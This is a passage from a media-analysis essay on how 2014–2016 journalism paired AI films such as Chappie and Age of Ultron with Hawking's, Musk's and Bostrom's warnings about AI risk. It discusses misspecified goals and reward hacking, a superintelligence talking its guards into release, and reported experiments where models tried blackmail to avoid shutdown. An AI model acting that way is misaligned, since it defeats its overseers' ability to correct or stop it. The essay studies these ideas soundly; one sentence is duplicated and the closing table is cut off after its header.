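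Two years later, Blomkamp complained in Den of Geek's *Looking back at Chappie, with director Neill Blomkamp* that critics had misunderstood the film's subject. "It's not about AI," he said. "Ex Machina's about AI." He had wanted to ask what it means to be sentient. Garland had suspected that the AI films of the time had nothing to do with AIs. If both directors were right, the press used their films to discuss a subject that neither had meant to address.

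### From extinction to robot rights

Luke Moffett, a law lecturer at Queen's University Belfast, discussed sentience in an article for The Conversation. He quoted Hawking, Gates and Musk, and explained that an AI able to rewrite its own programming might see people as "unwanted competitors for scarce resources". This is a good short version of the argument because it doesn't assume that the AI hates people. But Moffett then wrote that "such use of robots" might not be far off, and gave the example of Predator drones, which people control. He then discussed the campaign against autonomous weapons, Asimov's three laws of robotics, and finally the rights of robots.

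Moffett's legal training helped him assess Asimov's three laws. The first forbids a robot to harm a human, the second makes it obey orders, and the third lets it protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before. Moffett pointed out that laws are hard enough to write for humans, and that writing them without loopholes for a machine with vast processing power would be much harder. This is a lawyer's version of the misspecified goal problem. He thought the only answer was to program robots with "an innate respect for human life", but nobody knew how to specify that. His example was Chappie, who protects his maker and adopted family "more often than not", which is too unreliable for a safety standard.

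Moffett wanted conscious robots to have "some basic rights of existence" along with a responsibility to protect humanity. The idea is worth considering for the reasons Garland gave, but it conflicts with the safety measures mentioned earlier in the article, because people who recognize a machine's right to exist can't freely switch it off when it misbehaves.

Two other outlets republished the article with different emphases. The World Economic Forum ran it as *Do robots need rights?*, with a photograph of Honda's Asimo robot and a note that publication didn't imply endorsement. The South African site TechCentral ran it on 13 March, the weekend *Chappie* opened there. Although Musk has only one sentence in Moffett's text, TechCentral put a picture of him in the middle of the article, with a caption about mankind's biggest existential threat.

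### A kind robot and a safe one

Coverage of *Chappie* discussed curing disease, exploring space and the interests of the machine, topics that coverage of frightening films seldom reached. With no killer robot to discuss, some reporters also explained how a machine might do harm without malice. Grush explained this best, reporting Fink's view that even a robot brought up by the most benevolent people might be neither compassionate nor evil, and might think in a way that humans couldn't follow.

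Her account of goals is less reliable. She wrote that programmed goals would help people predict a robot's behavior, and that the danger was a robot that could change its goals at will. Bostrom feared nearly the opposite, and his paperclip machine is dangerous because it keeps the goal its makers gave it.

Several writers also treated self-awareness as the point where danger begins. NBC's reporter wrote that robots might start to modify themselves once they were sentient, and the Christian Science Monitor's reporter traced the public's unease to the same step. Good's argument, however, requires only a machine that is skilled at designing machines. Michael Szollosy, a researcher at Sheffield Robotics, distinguished intelligence from self-awareness in *Chappie* (2015), a review for the British Psychological Society, where he wrote that "massive intelligence does not equate to emotional self-awareness."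 He thought the film worked as a fable about human violence but was no more a guide to robots than Aesop's fables are to foxes.

A scene in the film could have shown why a kind robot isn't necessarily a safe one. Grantland's *'Chappie' Accidents*, by the critic Alex Pappademas, describes how Deon has programmed Chappie not to use guns, so the gangster who wants him for a robbery gives him knives and throwing stars. Chappie is as sweet-natured as before, but the rule doesn't cover knives. Although Pappademas complained that the film "barely acknowledges the existential import" of its subject, the scene shows the researchers' problem on a small scale, and NBC's reporter could have used it instead of the office supplies example.

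Chappie's good nature also has limits. Smithsonian's writer noticed that he largely drops his morals when somebody tries to destroy him, and hurts people to defend himself. The Humanist's reviewer asked why Chappie, who learns within days to move a mind from one body to another, wouldn't learn enough to make human morality irrelevant to him. The reviewer supposed that the reason was his unexplained ability to feel.

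The idea that a humanlike machine would be safe persisted after the film's release. On the film's tenth anniversary, Ewing's *Neill Blomkamp's Underrated Sci-Fi Flop Sneakily Provided The Solution* recommended making AI more human and raising it with kindness, since Chappie's attachments make him reluctant to hurt anyone. The suggestion has some basis, because training does shape how a machine behaves. But Ewing didn't explain how to check whether a machine had learned to care about people or had just learned what its teachers liked to see.

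## Avengers: Age of Ultron: asking whether the villain could be real

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* opened in American cinemas eight weeks after *Chappie*. It took about $1.4 billion worldwide, more than thirteen times as much as *Transcendence* and far more than any other AI film of these years. Tony Stark and his fellow scientist Bruce Banner find an AI inside an alien gem and use it to complete Ultron, a program meant to defend the Earth. Once active, Ultron decides to wipe out humanity, builds himself metal bodies and tries to drop a city on the planet from a great height. The Avengers, a team of superheroes, stop him with help from the Vision, a kinder AI in a synthetic body.

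The film can't have been a response to the warnings. Philosophy Now's *Avengers Age of Ultron* traces the character to a 1968 comic, and shooting began before Hawking and his co-authors published their op-ed in April 2014. But the cast had heard of the warnings. The Christian Science Monitor ran Associated Press interviews with them as *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' stars discuss the positive effects, drawbacks of technology*. One actor thought it "not an accident" that the film had appeared just as Musk and Hawking were telling people to slow AI down, though neither man had asked for that in his best-known remarks. Another actor said, "If Elon Musk says it's the end of humanity, then I'm scared."

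### "Programmed to be malicious"

The press began linking the film to warnings about AI when the trailer came out, six months before the film. On 24 October 2014, two days after Marvel released the trailer, the Indian edition of Business Insider ran a Business Insider article by Dave Smith, *The Next 'Avengers' Movie Might Demonize Artificial Intelligence All Over Again* (2014). It opens with the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that Hollywood films make people afraid of technology. It then turns to Hawking and Musk, who Smith says had warned about what might happen if AI systems "were somehow programmed to be malicious".

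As evidence, Smith quoted the scientists' op-ed, which he credited to Hawking alone. In that passage, the scientists imagine AI outsmarting financial markets and developing weapons that people can't understand, and they conclude that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They don't mention anyone programming a machine to be malicious. The closest they come is saying that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and in that case any malice would be human.

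The two versions call for different remedies. If the danger were malicious programming, stopping malicious programmers would be enough. The op-ed asked whether anyone, including people who meant well, could control a very capable machine. But it never explained why such a machine would do harm, and Smith probably supplied the reason he knew from films.

Smith's paraphrase of the op-ed doesn't fit this film either. He quoted the studio's synopsis, in which Stark "tries to jumpstart a dormant peacekeeping program", so he knew that nobody had programmed Ultron to be malicious. The plot is closer to the op-ed than his summary is. Near the end of the article, he asked what would happen if humans became an "obstacle" between a robot and its objective, which is nearly Bostrom's argument, but by then readers had already read that Hawking was worried about malicious robots.

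Smith also attributed to Musk a "Terminator" scenario "more dangerous than nukes". Musk's tweet contained the nukes but no Terminator.

Musk had provided a much better quotation two weeks earlier, when he explained at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco how a machine could do harm without malice. According to ShortList's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*, he described a superintelligent machine whose "utility function", the measure of success it tries to maximize, was bad for humanity. If its job were to get rid of spam email, he said, it might determine that "the best way of getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans". This is the paperclip argument with a more familiar example. Geier (2014) put the example in his headline, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, but began the article with HAL, Skynet and the machines from *The Matrix*.

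Headline writers preferred to compare Musk with Tony Stark. After his remarks at MIT, the entertainment site The Mary Sue published *Elon Musk Is Afraid We Might Create Ultron*, which joked that whoever had thought of this marketing campaign deserved a raise. The machine Musk had actually mentioned was HAL. Because Stark builds Ultron, the comparison with him is less flattering than it looks.

In December 2014 the BBC published *Does rampant AI threaten humanity?*, a companion to its Hawking interview, with a picture of Ultron and a summary of the film's plot. In it, the novelist Charles Stross argued that nobody wants an AI that sets its own goals, because it would probably do the equivalent of lying on the sofa with a bowl of chips. He thought the danger lay with the people who choose a machine's goals. Bostrom could have accepted most of that, but he would have added that people with good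 intentions can also choose badly, as Stark does.

### The explainers of April and May

Around the film's release, science writers produced articles and videos on whether Ultron was possible. Some mentioned Hawking and Musk mainly as a reason to ask the question. The blurb for Nerdist's video *How Soon Will We Reach ULTRON-level AI?* (2015), presented by Kyle Hill, says the two men "often warn us" about advanced AI but doesn't explain what they were warning about. It then asks when such AI will arrive and whether to be wary of Siri.

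Joe Hanson took up the question in PBS's *Is Ultron Inevitable?* (2015), an episode of his web series *It's Okay to Be Smart*. According to a blog post with the same title, *Is Ultron inevitable?* (2015), he argued that computer hardware was already close to matching the brain and that software was holding AI back. If people designed the software to benefit humanity, they should be able to stop it from going bad, at least until machines learned to think for themselves. But Stark does design Ultron to benefit humanity, so good intentions can't be enough. The video makes this point better through its guest presenter, Jake Roper, who plays a superintelligent robot that only wants to make people happy. Bostrom had used that goal as an example of how things could go wrong.

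ScienceAlert recommended the episode because people like Hawking and Musk were worried. Its writer usefully explained that the AI running traffic signals or lifts can do only one job, so it can break down but can't decide to do something else. The writer then wrongly claimed that experts had agreed on when machines would overtake people, and readers had to watch the video to learn the date.

In *‘Avengers: Age of Ultron’ and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Discover, Zehr (2015) quoted Musk, Gates and Hawking and looked for evidence in DeepMind's Atari program, as Seth Fletcher had done for *Chappie*. The program learned each game separately, from scratch, but Zehr thought the experiment tested whether it could use lessons from one game to master another, and concluded that it was "basically thinking on its own". The result was impressive because one design worked for so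 many games, but it didn't show a machine carrying its skills into new situations.

Zehr also wrote that Hawking had co-authored an article saying that AI could be the "worst mistake in history". Hawking and his co-authors had used that phrase about dismissing AI, not building it. The press had by then been making the same error for a year.

The most original part of Zehr's article is its remedy, "collaborative intelligence", which the computer scientist Susan Epstein had proposed. Engineers would deliberately build machines that can't do everything, so that people have to keep working with them. A machine that needs people has less opportunity to act against them. But somebody else can sell a machine without those limits, and Zehr admitted that the idea goes against the general urge to automate. The article explains how people might lose control of AI, but not why an AI outside their control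 would harm them.

### Motive and opportunity

In the Conversation article *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us*, Peter McOwan, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, asked whether a villain like Ultron could be real. He didn't mention Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. He treated Ultron as a suspect who needs motive and opportunity, and wrote that AI villains in films usually have one of two motives. HAL and Ava want to avoid being shut down. Ultron applies logic too zealously, which McOwan compared to preferring a stopped clock to one that runs two seconds slow, because the stopped clock is exactly right twice a day.

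The clock illustrates a misspecified goal. Anyone who scores clocks by how often they are exactly right will choose the useless one, without any malice. McOwan also noticed that Ultron's reasoning combines "brittle logic" with "indifference to life". But he thought real AI was unlikely to turn out like this, because it could already handle uncertainty mathematically and people built it to provide useful services. Handling uncertainty helps a machine judge what is true, but it doesn't correct a bad goal, and a machine that estimates probabilities well may pursue a bad goal more effectively.

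On opportunity, McOwan pointed out that AI already decided who could borrow money, helped to pick people for travel watch lists and gave shoppers instructions at supermarket tills. To rule the world, these systems would have to work together, but they used different languages, data and rules. He thought this was about as likely as an Apple Mac being compatible with an alien spaceship, as one is in *Independence Day*. That is a strong argument against separate systems spontaneously joining up, but a weaker one against Bostrom's single superintelligent machine, which would be an excellent programmer and could presumably deal with incompatible software, as human programmers do every day.

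Nina Nesseth, in The Mary Sue's *Sci-Fi Science*, also didn't mention Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. She explained how machines learn, starting with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by playing thousands of games against itself. Her article is clear about how a machine might acquire abilities nobody wrote into it, but it doesn't discuss what goals the machine would pursue with them.

Bill Gardner, a health services researcher, discussed Bostrom in a guest post for Mother Jones on the film's opening weekend. He told readers that they would probably dismiss the film's premise, then gave Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion, which could leave machines as far above people as Einstein is above a beetle. He also gave the philosopher John Searle's counterargument that computers lack consciousness and motivation, so if killer drones ever hunted humanity, it would be because people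 had programmed them to.

Gardner replied that Searle had never shown why machines with autonomy and general intelligence must always be impossible. A shorter answer is that a paperclip machine needs no feelings or motives of its own, since its makers supply the goal. Searle's objection is therefore much stronger against Ultron, who broods about his purpose, than against Bostrom's argument.

Popular Science, which had published Erik Sofge's attack on fears of superintelligence in January, had published the best of the explainers by 20 May. *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* begins with Ultron's claim that "there's only one path to peace: your extinction". The writer connects this to what Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that has to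 prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into a computer to do it.

Bostrom also told the magazine what people might do about it. They could limit what the AI is able to do, for example by keeping it off the internet and giving it no robotic arms. He thought this would help only in the early stages, because a superintelligence might talk its human guards into letting it out. So he preferred to shape what the AI wants, and considered four ways:

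- Give it rules, such as Asimov's laws. Somebody then has to choose the right rules and express them in code.
- Give it modest goals. But it is hard to define what counts as a small effect on the world.
- Start with a less intelligent AI that is already benevolent, and make it cleverer without corrupting it.
- Have the AI learn what people value, or predict which actions they would have approved of.

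Even the last might fail, he said, because an AI can learn what people value without being motivated to pursue it. The optimists about *Chappie* needed to answer this objection. The magazine had used a superhero film to lead its readers to a fairly complete account of the problem. When the political site Hot Air reprinted part of the article, it started after the passage about Ultron, and the extract lost nothing important.

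### A warning from the studios' own magazine

In April, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, including Marvel's owner Disney, published *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?* in its online magazine, The Credits. The article's main source was James Barrat, a documentary-maker whose book *Our Final Invention* Musk had recommended on Twitter along with Bostrom's, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. Barrat thought people should be scared, and that seeing so many fictional machines go wrong may have desensitized viewers to the importance of the issue. "In Hollywood movies you can bet that humans always win," he said, but there is no such guarantee in reality.

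Barrat's argument contains two ideas. One is that people who have seen dozens of killer robots stop paying attention to the subject. The other is that they still pay attention but expect a happy ending. The second is more convincing, because a studio planning sequels can hardly let the villain win, and the article notes that Marvel had announced films up to 2020. Barrat gave no evidence about viewers for either. The scientists' 2014 op-ed had raised a similar worry, that a film would make their subject look like mere science fiction.

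Barrat also gave the magazine's readers a real-world reason for concern. In August 2012, a trading software error cost Knight Capital, a large American stock trader, $460 million. He said such errors "won't be okay" once complex algorithms control missile defence and water systems. He expected a superintelligence to have a drive to survive, and to exist in the cloud, where nobody could unplug it. He also said that the short-term worry is who controls AI, and the long-term worry is whether anyone can control it. This remark comes almost word for word from the op-ed, which the article doesn't mention.

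Two researchers from the University of Washington disagreed with him. Hannaneh Hajishirzi didn't think AI would "turn evil", and said it would be at least 25 years before any AI could act against its designers. That estimate now looks too long, given the experiments Stone described in 2025, in which models tried blackmail to avoid being turned off. Daniel Weld called it far-fetched that an AI would "come up with free will, motivation and try to hurt us", and was more worried about cybercrime.

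Both experts gave reasonable answers to the headline's question about an evil AI, but that question came from the film and was the wrong one to ask. Barrat had described a machine that pursues its goals powerfully, which need not be evil, so the experts were rebutting the film rather than Barrat. Weld then conceded much of what worried Bostrom when he said that nobody had yet worked out how to program ethics.

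The studios' own magazine published a complaint about the effect of their films, but it did the studios no harm. Barrat blamed AI developers for the danger, not film-makers, and if the danger was real, a film about it became more topical. A24 had reached the same conclusion when it put Hawking and Musk in its trailer for *Ex Machina*. The article closes with the hope that if people and AI do battle, "we triumph as well", which is the expectation Barrat had warned about.

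Still, the article was more than promotion. Its writer interviewed three people, two of them AI researchers who disagreed with the main source, and told readers about two organisations working on the problem. The BBC's news story on the open letter had done none of this. Barrat also did little to promote the film, saying that his concerns had "kind of ruined that genre for me".

### Hawking's next speech

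Reporters usually started with the film and added an old warning, but in May 2015 some started with a new warning from Hawking and then mentioned the film. He spoke at the Zeitgeist conference in London on 12 May (the date ProPakistani gives), less than two weeks after the film's American release. He said that computers would overtake humans within 100 years, and that when they did, "we need to make sure the computers have goals aligned with ours".

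Hawking was famous enough to need no introduction, but Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* introduced him with the film anyway, telling readers who had seen *Age of Ultron* that they might "shift uncomfortably in their seats". It reported that humanity had "just 100 years left before the machines take over". Hawking had said "overtake", meaning that machines would become more capable than humans, which they could do without seizing power. His advice about goals was for that case.

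Ubergizmo's *Stephen Hawking Predicts Robot Apocalypse Within 100 Years* (2015) goes further. It opens with *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Age of Ultron*, in which machines try to destroy the human race, and then says that Hawking "has predicted that it will" happen. ProPakistani also names Ultron before quoting Hawking. BioEdge's *Brace yourself, humanity!* (2015) doesn't open with a film or mention robots before the quotation about goals, but its title is still alarming.

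Silicon UK's writer missed the connection between the film and the second half of what Hawking said. Hawking's BBC remarks had been about machines that redesign themselves, but now he was talking about goals. Age of Ultron, then the most popular film in the world, was about a machine whose makers gave it a goal and didn't get what they wanted. The article included both Hawking's remarks and the film, but used the film only to make readers nervous.

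### The order, the spite and the body

Ultron's order is a fair example of a misspecified goal. Writers described the order in slightly different ways. Human extinction would satisfy an order to bring peace, because there can be no wars without people, and it might also satisfy an order to protect the planet, but it would violate an order to protect humanity. Stark wanted all three and would have said they meant much the same thing, but a machine that took one of them literally would behave very differently from a machine that took another.

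The problem is still central to AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes it in terms that almost fit Stark's mistake, saying that even an AI that recognizes what people want "might follow the objectives they gave it, not the ones they meant to". Developers often train AI with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems find unintended ways to earn those rewards.

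 Developers often train AI with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems find unintended ways to collect them.

But the film soon moves on from this idea. In Newsday's summary, Ultron wants an extinction so that "new, hopefully improved life" can evolve. He is acting on his own low opinion of humanity, not on instructions. The Daily Beast's *Fear of an AI Planet* traces his hatred to Stark, whose self-loathing he picks up while reading his emails and conversations to work out what Stark wants. This worry is separate from Bostrom's, and it is reasonable, since today's chatbots learn from what people have written.

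The director, Joss Whedon, chose to make Ultron spiteful. He called stories like this one "our new Frankenstein myth" in remarks reprinted in *Joss Whedon Comments On Artificial Intelligence Aspect Of AVENGERS*, and wanted a robot who was "the most emotionally unstable person in the film". James Spader, who plays Ultron, called him "psychopathic" in GamesRadar's *James Spader discusses playing Ultron in Avengers 2*. Ultron's spite makes him entertaining, but it also suggests that a machine without anger would be safe. Stuart Russell dismissed Hollywood's evil machine consciousness as "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, and Hawking also rejected malice as the danger in answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

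Ultron's metal body is also misleading because it gives the heroes something to hit. The neuroscientist Dwayne Godwin made this criticism in *Building Ultron* (2015) two days after the American release, writing that once Ultron "placed himself in a bottle he could be defeated". He preferred the Ultron of the comics, who begins as an AI experiment and escapes human control by rapidly improving himself, with no alien gem. The film's Ultron explains his plan to his enemies and then fights them in the street. Godwin thought a real superintelligence might have motives that people couldn't follow and no reason to hurry. It could watch, wait and give events "gentle nudges" over several human lifetimes, and people are bad at noticing slow threats.

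## Features that declared a wave of AI films, 2015–2016

By the spring of 2015, enough AI films had come out for journalists to write about them as a group. Entertainment Weekly's *Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the (Movie) World* (2014) had already appeared on 26 December, before any of the 2015 releases opened, with three pages of text and five colour photographs. Computational Complexity's *Computers Turn Good and Evil* (2015), a post on a computer science blog, repeated the prediction and added the *Star Wars* droids, the hacker film *Blackhat* and a new *CSI* series.

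In December, the technology news site Vator (2015) published a feature close to what might be expected of the genre. Its writer had seen 105 of the year's films and picked out *Age of Ultron*, *Ex Machina* and *Chappie* as signs of the public's "deep distrust". The writer then quoted Hawking's BBC remarks and Musk's "biggest existential threat" warning. Instead of a sceptic, the feature quoted the investor Vinod Khosla, who was more worried about jobs. The writer also took Hawking's and Musk's concern as a sign that the technology was close, though Hawking had said in May only that computers would overtake people within 100 years.

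Most of the earlier features left out the famous warnings, and two of them didn't mention Hawking, Musk or Bostrom at all. The think tank IEET published one of these in March. It discussed three new films and others going back to *Metropolis* (1927), and attributed the fear of machines to people's dependence on phones and GPS. The other, ScreenCrush's *Rise of the Machines*, called dangerous AI "the year's most important cinematic trend" and blamed it partly on Hollywood's troubles with technology, such as piracy, streaming and a leaked *Batman v Superman* trailer.

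TheWrap reduced the warnings to a sentence in its feature on Hollywood's "growing obsession" with AI, published just after *Age of Ultron*'s opening weekend. The writer reported that unnamed "technology executives and scholars" had said AI needed close human supervision, especially in weapons and self-driving cars. This was vague, but closer to what the open letter's signatories wanted than most headlines about the letter. The feature's expert was Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington, whose work Amazon funded. He pointed out that people wary of the internet still shop on it. "That's what privacy policies are for," he said, and he expected the same to happen with AI. But a privacy policy restrains a company, and the warnings were about machines that their own makers might not be able to restrain.

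SiliconANGLE's *The 3 most terrifying A.I. films of the last 3 years* (2015) quoted Hawking, after joking that he might have got his views from *The Terminator*. It countered him with unnamed NASA scientists who thought that nobody was "even close" to an AI with a child's mind. That objection was about timing, but Hawking gave no date in the quoted remarks. The next paragraph begins, "But we're not here to talk about reality today", and the rest of the article is about films.

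The Hindu drew the oddest conclusion. Its writer suggested that if the year's films were "any indication", people could be very close to the point at which AI outstrips human control. But studios make films they expect to sell, so a run of AI films is not evidence of the state of computer science. The New Atlantis made that point in its own list of releases, and added that fiction can also "soften up" the public, so even a dark film may excite people more than it warns them. The Hindu's writer made a better point after watching Ultron: human language is imprecise, and a machine's misunderstanding of an instruction could be disastrous. That is close to the problem of a misspecified goal.

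It is also hard to tell how much of a wave there was, because none of these writers counted the AI films of earlier years and they chose films for their lists loosely. ScreenCrush's list included *Unfriended*, in which a dead girl's spirit torments teenagers over Skype. WhatCulture's *10 Biggest Movie Tropes Of 2015* included *The Martian*, about a man stranded on Mars. A writer using such loose criteria could find a wave of robot films in many other years.

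### Which came first

The dates make it very unlikely that the makers of the 2015 films were responding to Hawking, though a reader who finds a list of films next to a quotation from him may well assume so. Garland told Grbic (2015), in *"Ex Machina" Reimagines Artificial Intelligence*, that films take "two and a half years at least", and he told O'Sullivan of the Washington Post that the usual cycle was about three. By that reckoning, *Chappie*, which opened three months after Hawking's BBC interview, was under way long before the interview. Garland had written *Ex Machina* by about 2011, and *Age of Ultron* was already filming before the scientists' op-ed of April 2014.

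The warnings came too late to explain why anyone had made these films. *Terminator Genisys* was the last of the big 2015 releases and so the most likely to reflect them, but /Film's *40 Things We Learned On The Set Of 'Terminator'* describes a visit to the production in New Orleans on 11 July 2014, eight days after Bostrom's book went on sale in Britain and three weeks before Musk's tweet about nukes. ScreenCrush's list goes back further, to *Oblivion*, *Elysium* and *Her*, all from 2013. The warnings could still affect how studios sold a finished film, as they did with the American trailer for *Ex Machina*.

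Garland explained the wave of films by saying that AI was "in the zeitgeist", a remark that Den of Geek's *Ultron and the meaning of robots and AI in modern sci-fi movies* took from an interview with the website io9. He said a breakthrough in AI about three years earlier would have accounted for so many films at once, but he knew of none, so he attributed them, as in his other interviews, to people's unease about technology companies. There had been such a breakthrough in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, and much of the later boom in AI grew out of that result. But few people outside the field noticed, and Garland had written his first draft before then, so he may have been right about his own film.

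He also told WYPR (2015), a public radio station, that he had seen "a lot of anxiety floating around" about AI and wanted to address it, partly because he thought it was misplaced. So he was responding to a fear of AI, but not to Hawking's or Musk's version of it.

The people making *Genisys* talked about phones. In *Terminator Resurrected*, Kastrenakes's report from the set that summer, producer David Ellison said, "We've invited Skynet into our homes," and gave the queues outside Apple stores as an example. Dana Goldberg, another producer, described restaurants where everyone is texting and nobody speaks. Alan Taylor, the director, said that audiences no longer lay awake over nuclear war and had "a different set of fears". The plot reflects these concerns, as Skynet reaches the public as Genisys, an operating system that people are eager to install.

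Mark Digby, who designed the sets of *Ex Machina*, gave TheWrap a similar reason, saying that voice recognition on phones had "allowed us to dream a bit further". In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors had listed Siri among their signs of progress. The film-makers and the scientists had probably noticed some of the same products, which explains the coincidence better than either group following the other.

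In 2017 James Cameron, who had directed the first two *Terminator* films, was planning another with Ellison. In an interview on the website of Ellison's company, Skydance, Cameron cited Musk's and Hawking's warnings about the survival of the human race as a reason to update the story, and said, "What was science fiction in the '80s is now imminent."

### Selling *Terminator Genisys*

The first trailer for *Genisys* came out in the same week as Hawking's BBC interview. Vice's *We Asked a Robotics Expert to Break Down the ‘Terminator’* said it could hardly have been better timed, and named Hawking, Musk and Bostrom together, which few film writers did. It called Bostrom the "high priest of the killer robot crowd" and said Hawking believed that AI "will one day annihilate the human race", though he had said that it could. The expert, McGill University roboticist Gregory Dudek, said that he would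 sooner worry about cats and dogs taking over, and that being clever about many things doesn't mean knowing everything.

Dudek was answering a question about robots that "become evil and take over", an idea from the films. He said robots wouldn't have to fight people because "they'd just have to love us to death." Bostrom could have agreed that a capable machine has little reason to start a fight it can avoid.

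In June the film's promoters paired it with the warnings. HuffPost (2015) published a list of reasons to take AI seriously and told readers that it had "partnered with" *Terminator Genisys*. Under the heading "An Elite Opposition Is Forming", the list includes Hawking's remark about the end of the human race, Musk's $10 million and the open letter of January. The letter's signatories included the founders of DeepMind and the head of AI research at Facebook, who did not oppose AI. The list ends with the film's plot and release date.

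Some of it is careless. To show that computers had overtaken the brain, the writer cited an estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second for the brain and "almost 34^16" for the fastest supercomputer. The second figure would make the computer more than 300 million times as fast as the brain. The writer presumably meant 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which would make it about three times as fast. Even that would show only that the hardware was fast, while Hawking's warning was about what a machine might do with its abilities.

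News reporters sometimes used a film much more effectively. Stuart Russell spoke in Washington on 30 June, the day before *Genisys* opened. Medill (2015), a journalism school's news service, began its report with one sentence about *Ex Machina* and went straight on to Russell's explanation. He said that if a system takes in more information than a person and looks further ahead, and its goals aren't exactly the same as that person's, "then you have a problem."

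### The letter on autonomous weapons

Four weeks after *Genisys* opened, AI researchers published a letter that really was about killer robots. According to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), more than 1,000 of them, including Russell, wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They feared that if one major military power built such weapons, others would follow. Such weapons need not be clever, and they are dangerous because they would do what their owners want. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet turns on its owners, a different problem that calls for a different remedy. Vator's writer later reported that Hawking and Musk wanted AI never to be used in warfare, which went further than the letter.

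Several articles about the open letter against AI weapons referred to the Terminator films. The Next Web's *Musk and Hawking lead 1,000 strong call for AI weapons ban* (2015) begins with Skynet. City A.M.'s *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak call for ban* opens with the joke that no petition ever stopped the Terminator. The Middle East blog Informed Comment ran its copy of the letter under the headline *Ban real-life Terminator Robots! So say Hawking, Wozniak, Musk, Chomsky* (2015). ShortList's *Tech giants sign open letter against Terminator-style AI weapons* opens with an instruction to forget "Terminator references", although its headline contains one.

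These features may not have been typical. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015), compiled by an intern at Human Rights Watch, lists 1,821 articles in dozens of languages. Among the first 45 headlines, all in English, only BuzzFeed's mentions Terminators. Fifteen contain the phrase "killer robot" or "killer robots", which campaigners used themselves, and 34 name Hawking. The sample is small and covers only the first few days. At least nine of the 45 articles are about a question-and-answer session that Hawking was holding on Reddit, so the total of 1,821 is somewhat inflated. Still, headline writers evidently relied on Hawking far more than on *The Terminator*.

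Pictures are harder to judge, because the list records only headlines. The Guardian's report, which survives as a repost, TRANSCEND Media Service's *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking Urge Ban on Warfare AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), carried a film still and a caption about weapons "as depicted within the Terminator sci-fi franchise". But ABC News illustrated Newcomb (2015), *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want to Save the World From Killer Robots*, with an agency picture whose caption named three signatories, and Business Insider India's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and over 1,000 AI researchers co-signed* (2015) had a photograph taken by an American airman. Terminator pictures were common enough that researchers complained about them, but these examples can't show that most reports used them.

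Editors used pictures from films even without a new release. Good Authority, a political science site, pointed out that when diplomats met at the United Nations in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, more than a year before *Genisys*, Reuters ran a picture from *The Terminator* and the Wall Street Journal ran one from *RoboCop*. After Musk and more than a hundred company leaders signed another letter in August 2017, EUobserver's *'Killer robots' are not about Terminator* speculated that photo editors had had "a field day".

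*Genisys* did prompt at least one article about the letter, though not until November. PBH Network's *Why The World's Greatest Minds Think Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's Greatest Threat* (2015) compares Skynet with MonsterMind, an American cyber-defence program that Edward Snowden had described and HuffPost's list had also mentioned. It includes two stills from the film, mentions that the Blu-ray is out, and brings up the letter near the end.

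### 2016

The evidence for 2016 is too thin to show whether journalists used *Morgan*, HBO's series *Westworld* or the March victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol as occasions to repeat the warnings. It does suggest that the press continued to use films, as well as real events, as reasons to cover AI. Hawking repeated his warning in October, and The Conversation reported it from the launch of a research centre at Cambridge, with no film involved. But *Ex Machina*, by then an Oscar winner, was the starting point for a panel on AI in UChicago News' *Scientists discuss*. In March 2017, Scientific American's *Ghost in the Sell* used the film *Ghost in the Shell* as an occasion to ask experts which films had got AI right.

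Asking experts to rate AI films had become a small genre. *Which Movies Get Artificial Intelligence Right?*, by sciencehabit, described a panel that the journal *Science* had assembled in July 2015, which gave *Her* high marks and *Chappie* low ones. CNET also asked experts to rate films in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo's victory, in a feature that CBS News reprinted as *When Hollywood does AI, it's fun but farfetched*. Its writer quoted Musk's "demon" remark near the top and didn't mention AlphaGo. No AI film had just come out, and most of those discussed were more than ten years old.

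The experts agreed that no film was realistic and nearly all disliked *The Terminator*, but they did not agree that the danger was imaginary. Some told CNET that robot apocalypses distract people from the real risk. The writer summed up that risk as a machine that has to cure cancer, has access to nuclear codes and wipes out humanity to finish the job. Some experts liked *Ex Machina* because they thought it showed a similar risk, with machines that simply followed their programming and were indifferent to human values. The headline's word "farfetched" described the films fairly, but someone who read only the headline could easily have thought it referred to the risk.

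## What the coverage kept and lost of the researchers' argument

Journalists who paired AI films with real warnings nearly always kept the stakes and a famous name. They usually left out the reason a machine might do harm, the uncertainty about timing and the call for research. The films can't be the only cause of these omissions, because some reports that mentioned no film left out the same things.

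The table compares fifteen items from 2014 to 2016, including film reviews, news reports, a trailer and the scientists' own op-ed. They came from searches that combined AI films with the names of Hawking, Musk and Bostrom. These searches were much less likely to find reviews that named no scientist, so the items show how films and scientists were paired but not how often. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), written for Fortune the day before *Chappie* opened, is the only item not discussed earlier. It cites the film as an example of optimism about AI.

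In the mechanisms column, "self-improvement" means the writer reported Hawking's point about machines that redesign themselves, and "goals" means the writer explained how a machine could do harm by pursuing an objective that differs from what people want.

| Item | Who made the link | What was news | Names used | Mechanism | Expert interviewed | Film agreed with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
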